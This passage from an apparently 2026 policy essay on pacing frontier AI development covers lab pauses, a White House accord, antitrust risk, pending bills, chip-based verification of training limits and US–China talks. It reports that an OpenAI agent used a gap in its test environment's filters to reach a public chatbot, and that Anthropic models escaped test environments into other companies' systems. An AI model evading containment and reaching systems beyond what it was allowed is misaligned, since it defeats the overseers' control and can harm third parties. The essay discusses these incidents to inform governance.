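OpenAI stopped some of its work twice that summer and autumn without waiting for its rivals. On August 18, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributed the first slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and to early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in the company's safety policy. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had begun slowing work on Astra by August 7. Axios reported that the August 18 announcement covered a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning. OpenAI also moved resources to safety work, according to *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026).

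Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face incident proved insufficient. On September 20, an agent assigned to look up information found a gap in the filters around its test environment and used it to reach a public chatbot. The Beijing business newspaper 北京商报 reports in *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026) that OpenAI's monitors raised an alarm within 15 minutes and that human reviewers received it 3 minutes later. OpenAI stopped training and testing its newest models, and stopped running them with access to tools. It abandoned the training run in which the escape happened. Customers could still use ChatGPT and the paid API.

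The second pause lasted until October 1, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026). By then OpenAI had cut its frontier training off from the live internet and built a system that can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an order.

Anthropic also slowed some of its work, though apparently because of its own accidents and not to match OpenAI. Its models had escaped from outside test environments and entered other companies' systems. 北京商报 reports that Anthropic responded by moving about 150 product engineers to security and reliability, freezing some of its reinforcement-learning environments and suspending non-essential training. So OpenAI's closest rival was not using all of its capacity to pull ahead.

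OpenAI does not appear to have lost ground. By September 11, Astra was on the market and in such demand that OpenAI had stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan. On September 29, in the middle of the second pause, the company presented many new products. It was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In October its best model was still level with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's general index.

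But the pauses were too short for any loss to be visible. If the first lasted its planned two weeks, the two together took about 25 days, and neither stopped everything. At the rate OpenAI's scores had been rising on that index, 25 days of progress would add about 1.4 points, too little to measure reliably. Still, a lab that says it can't stop for even two weeks now has to explain how its situation differs from OpenAI's.

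Rivals also depended on OpenAI to tell them whether it had paused. It announced the second pause on September 25, five days after the escape. If it had quietly started training again that week, other labs would have had no reliable way to find out.

### The White House accord

The White House accord of September 29 deals mainly with how each company supervises itself. Besides the monitoring, audits and board oversight described earlier, the companies agreed to keep their models from hacking into other systems in unintended ways, and to meet regularly to set safety standards. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, reports that the text leaves open whether these measures should eventually become law. President Trump called the accord morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

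The accord helps mainly by making the labs' behaviour visible. An outside auditor could notice a lab breaking a limit, but the accord sets no limits or penalties, which is why Gan expects the labs to keep racing. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, and Karpf replied that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them. The same objection applies to the accord. Coverage is also incomplete, because no Chinese company signed.

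The people involved immediately disagreed about what should come next. Trump's adviser David Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety and treated the matter as settled, while Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". The clearest act of restraint since then, Anthropic's November 30 pause in releasing advanced models, was again taken by one company alone.

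### Whether rivals may agree to slow down

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down whenever it likes, even after seeing a rival do so, provided that each decides for itself. The legal risk begins when rivals agree to make their decisions depend on each other's.

Four subscribers to AI services tested this almost immediately. On September 18 they sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's SpaceXAI, arguing that the companies had agreed to improve their products more slowly. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they want an injunction and treble damages (three times the harm they can prove). They allege that the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", with Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies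 as the acceptance. Their complaint contains no leaked documents. An OpenAI executive had also confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for some safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for one before starting. The plaintiffs cite both remarks as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. They don't object to any company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking for regulation, according to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026).

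I think the suit's weakest point is that the companies' public statements contain no agreed speed, date or level. The statement "Dario is right" is weak evidence of a contract. Only an agreement with those details would slow anyone down, but it would also be much easier to attack in court. According to *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026), the case was still at an early stage on October 3, and no court had yet certified the subscribers as representatives of a class.

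Older cases suggest that labs shouldn't rely on good intentions. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings. The court answered that competitors can't defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful, which is close to what the labs would have to claim.

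Agreements to hold back technology have also led to antitrust cases. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of conspiring to delay equipment that reduces pollution, and they settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. AI labs would say they were withholding something dangerous, while the carmakers withheld technology that would have protected the public. A judge might accept that distinction, but the labs' lawyers couldn't guarantee it.

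The president's presence at the accord's signing doesn't solve the problem either. In 1940 the Supreme Court rejected oil companies' defence that federal officials had known about and gone along with their scheme to raise petrol prices. Labs that want a binding limit need more formal permission.

| Route | What it would do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Congress or a regulator sets the limit | Labs obey a rule, so they need no agreement with each other | It takes time and votes |
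| Congress grants an exemption | Labs could agree on limits within set bounds | They might use it to fix prices or keep out newcomers |
| The president sponsors a voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act | Companies get a defence against antitrust suits, as makers of medical supplies did in 2020 | The president has to want one, and must tie it to national defence |
| The Justice Department reviews a plan in advance | It says whether it intends to sue | Private plaintiffs could still sue |

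Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would give an exemption to companies this powerful. Hanley and Rao (2026) call the labs' request "a ruse" in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss speed could easily discuss prices or customers too. Having a government official in the room, publishing a record of the meetings, and making the exemption expire unless Congress renews it would all reduce that danger.

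Labs can do a lot without an exemption. They can warn each other about accidents and develop common safety tests that anyone may use. Lab A could also publish the safety problem it found, and if Lab B then stopped to fix its own models, B would be acting for its own reasons.

### What the bills before Congress would change

Congress could make an agreement unnecessary by binding all American labs at once. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could evaluate frontier models and block dangerous ones, but they differ on speed:

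- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. A lab could still use an unreleased model to build the next one.
- The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways they didn't intend.

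The SAFE AI Act comes closest to meeting the first four needs. It would make Amodei's embedded evaluators a legal requirement, backed by real penalties. But most of its measures would take effect only 18 months after it passed, and D is 8 months behind A.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to go much further with their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would pause advanced AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, according to a November article in Reason. That month, Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress. That ban would address the danger that worries Amodei most, but a regulator would have to decide how much help from AI counts as "building".

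Any of these bills would face a hostile president. Trump rejected the labs' calls for regulation in September and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "conspiracy", and most Republicans have taken a similar position. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is more hopeful about domestic rules than international ones, but fairly pessimistic about both. It adds that political will could change dramatically as AI starts to transform the world.

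### Checking a limit on training

A lab will be reluctant to stop if it can't tell whether its rivals have stopped too. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm that can hide its progress gains a lead before anyone reacts. Within one country, the simplest remedy is to embed evaluators in the labs, where they could read training logs, talk to engineers and see which models the staff use. The evaluators would need permission to report a breach to the other labs or a regulator, and Anthropic's redactions of METR's findings show how much a company may want to withhold.

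Governments that don't trust each other would need evidence that doesn't depend on the company's cooperation. Training a frontier model takes so many chips that they are the obvious thing to watch. Yonadav Shavit proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Each chip occasionally saves a fingerprint of the model it is training.
2. The developer keeps a record of the training run, including its data and settings.
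3. Inspectors take the fingerprints from a sample of chips and rerun parts of the training to see whether the record is true.
4. Governments track who owns large numbers of chips, so that nobody can build a big unrecorded cluster.

Inspectors could also look for data centres. At about 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a site with 100,000 chips needs 150 megawatts, about as much as a small city. Satellites and electricity records would probably reveal it. A site with 5,000 chips would be much easier to hide, but much less useful for overtaking the leading AI developers.

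Reinforcement learning makes inspection harder, because a model attempting practice tasks looks a lot like one answering customers. A lab that kept its services running during a pause could disguise some training as ordinary business, so inspectors would have to check whether the model's parameters were changing. The fourth part of Shavit's method already faces a problem too, because smugglers may have taken around a million Nvidia chips into China. The employees who signed the July letter were right that usable tools for this don't yet exist.

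### Talks between the United States and China

American and Chinese leaders have started to talk about AI, but they have not announced a limit on its development. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. At a second meeting, in Shenzhen in November, Trump said the two sides had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. The Chinese account said that AI should be "always under human control", as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

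US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had also agreed that humans must take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements released after the talks. Such an agreement would cover how armies use AI, so even if both governments kept it, their companies could go on training stronger models as fast as before.

The incident channel may prove more useful for pacing. If a Chinese lab had an escape like the one at Hugging Face and Beijing reported it, each government would learn that the other faced the same danger. Each might then be more willing to hold back if the other did.

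China has so far been suspicious of pacing, calling it a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*. It has some grounds for suspicion, since Amodei says pacing would let companies do safety work without giving up the American lead, and his second step includes only companies in democracies. A Chinese official could reasonably ask why China should accept a slowdown designed to keep it behind. Beijing would probably take an offer seriously only if it included something China wants, such as looser chip controls, in return for inspections. So far the United States has not publicly offered to pause if China does.

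### A 6-month pause by labs A, B and C

Suppose the government orders A, B and C to stay at their present levels for 6 months. They need no agreement with each other, and evaluators in each lab report to a regulator. A finishes its repair and shares it with the other two. D keeps its present pace. At the end of the 6 months, D is still 2 months short of A's level, and A is still ahead of B and C.

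The plan has some slack, but not much.

| What could go wrong | When someone passes A's present level before the 6 months are up |
|---|---|
| A secretly resumes training | Almost at once |
| B secretly resumes at the start | After 2 months |
| C secretly resumes at the start | After 4 months |
| D speeds up | If it goes more than a third faster than now |
| D is closer than anyone thought | If it is less than 6 months behind |

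A therefore needs the closest monitoring, although its managers may think they are more careful than their rivals. Inspectors who take 3 months to discover a breach could still catch C in time, but not B. If B starts cheating after the fourth month, it can't pass A's level before the pause ends, though it would come out of the pause with an unfair advantage.

If the limit were voluntary, a lab that refused to join would do as much damage as one that cheated from the start. The delay would be only 2 months without B, or 4 without C. The regulator also has to decide in advance how to respond if a lab breaks the limit. If the only response is to let the others start again, a single breach ends the pause before A has finished the repair. A large fine or a temporary loss of access to new chips could punish B while A and C remained paused.

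The repair might also take longer than expected. If it took 8 months, A would finish just as D caught up, and if it took 9, A would finish a month too late.

Even a successful pause cuts the lead over D from 8 months to 2. If A found another serious problem the following year, a second 6-month pause without D would delay the frontier by only 2 months. The first pause gives the two governments 6 months to bring D into an agreement while A, B and C still have a lead to bargain with.
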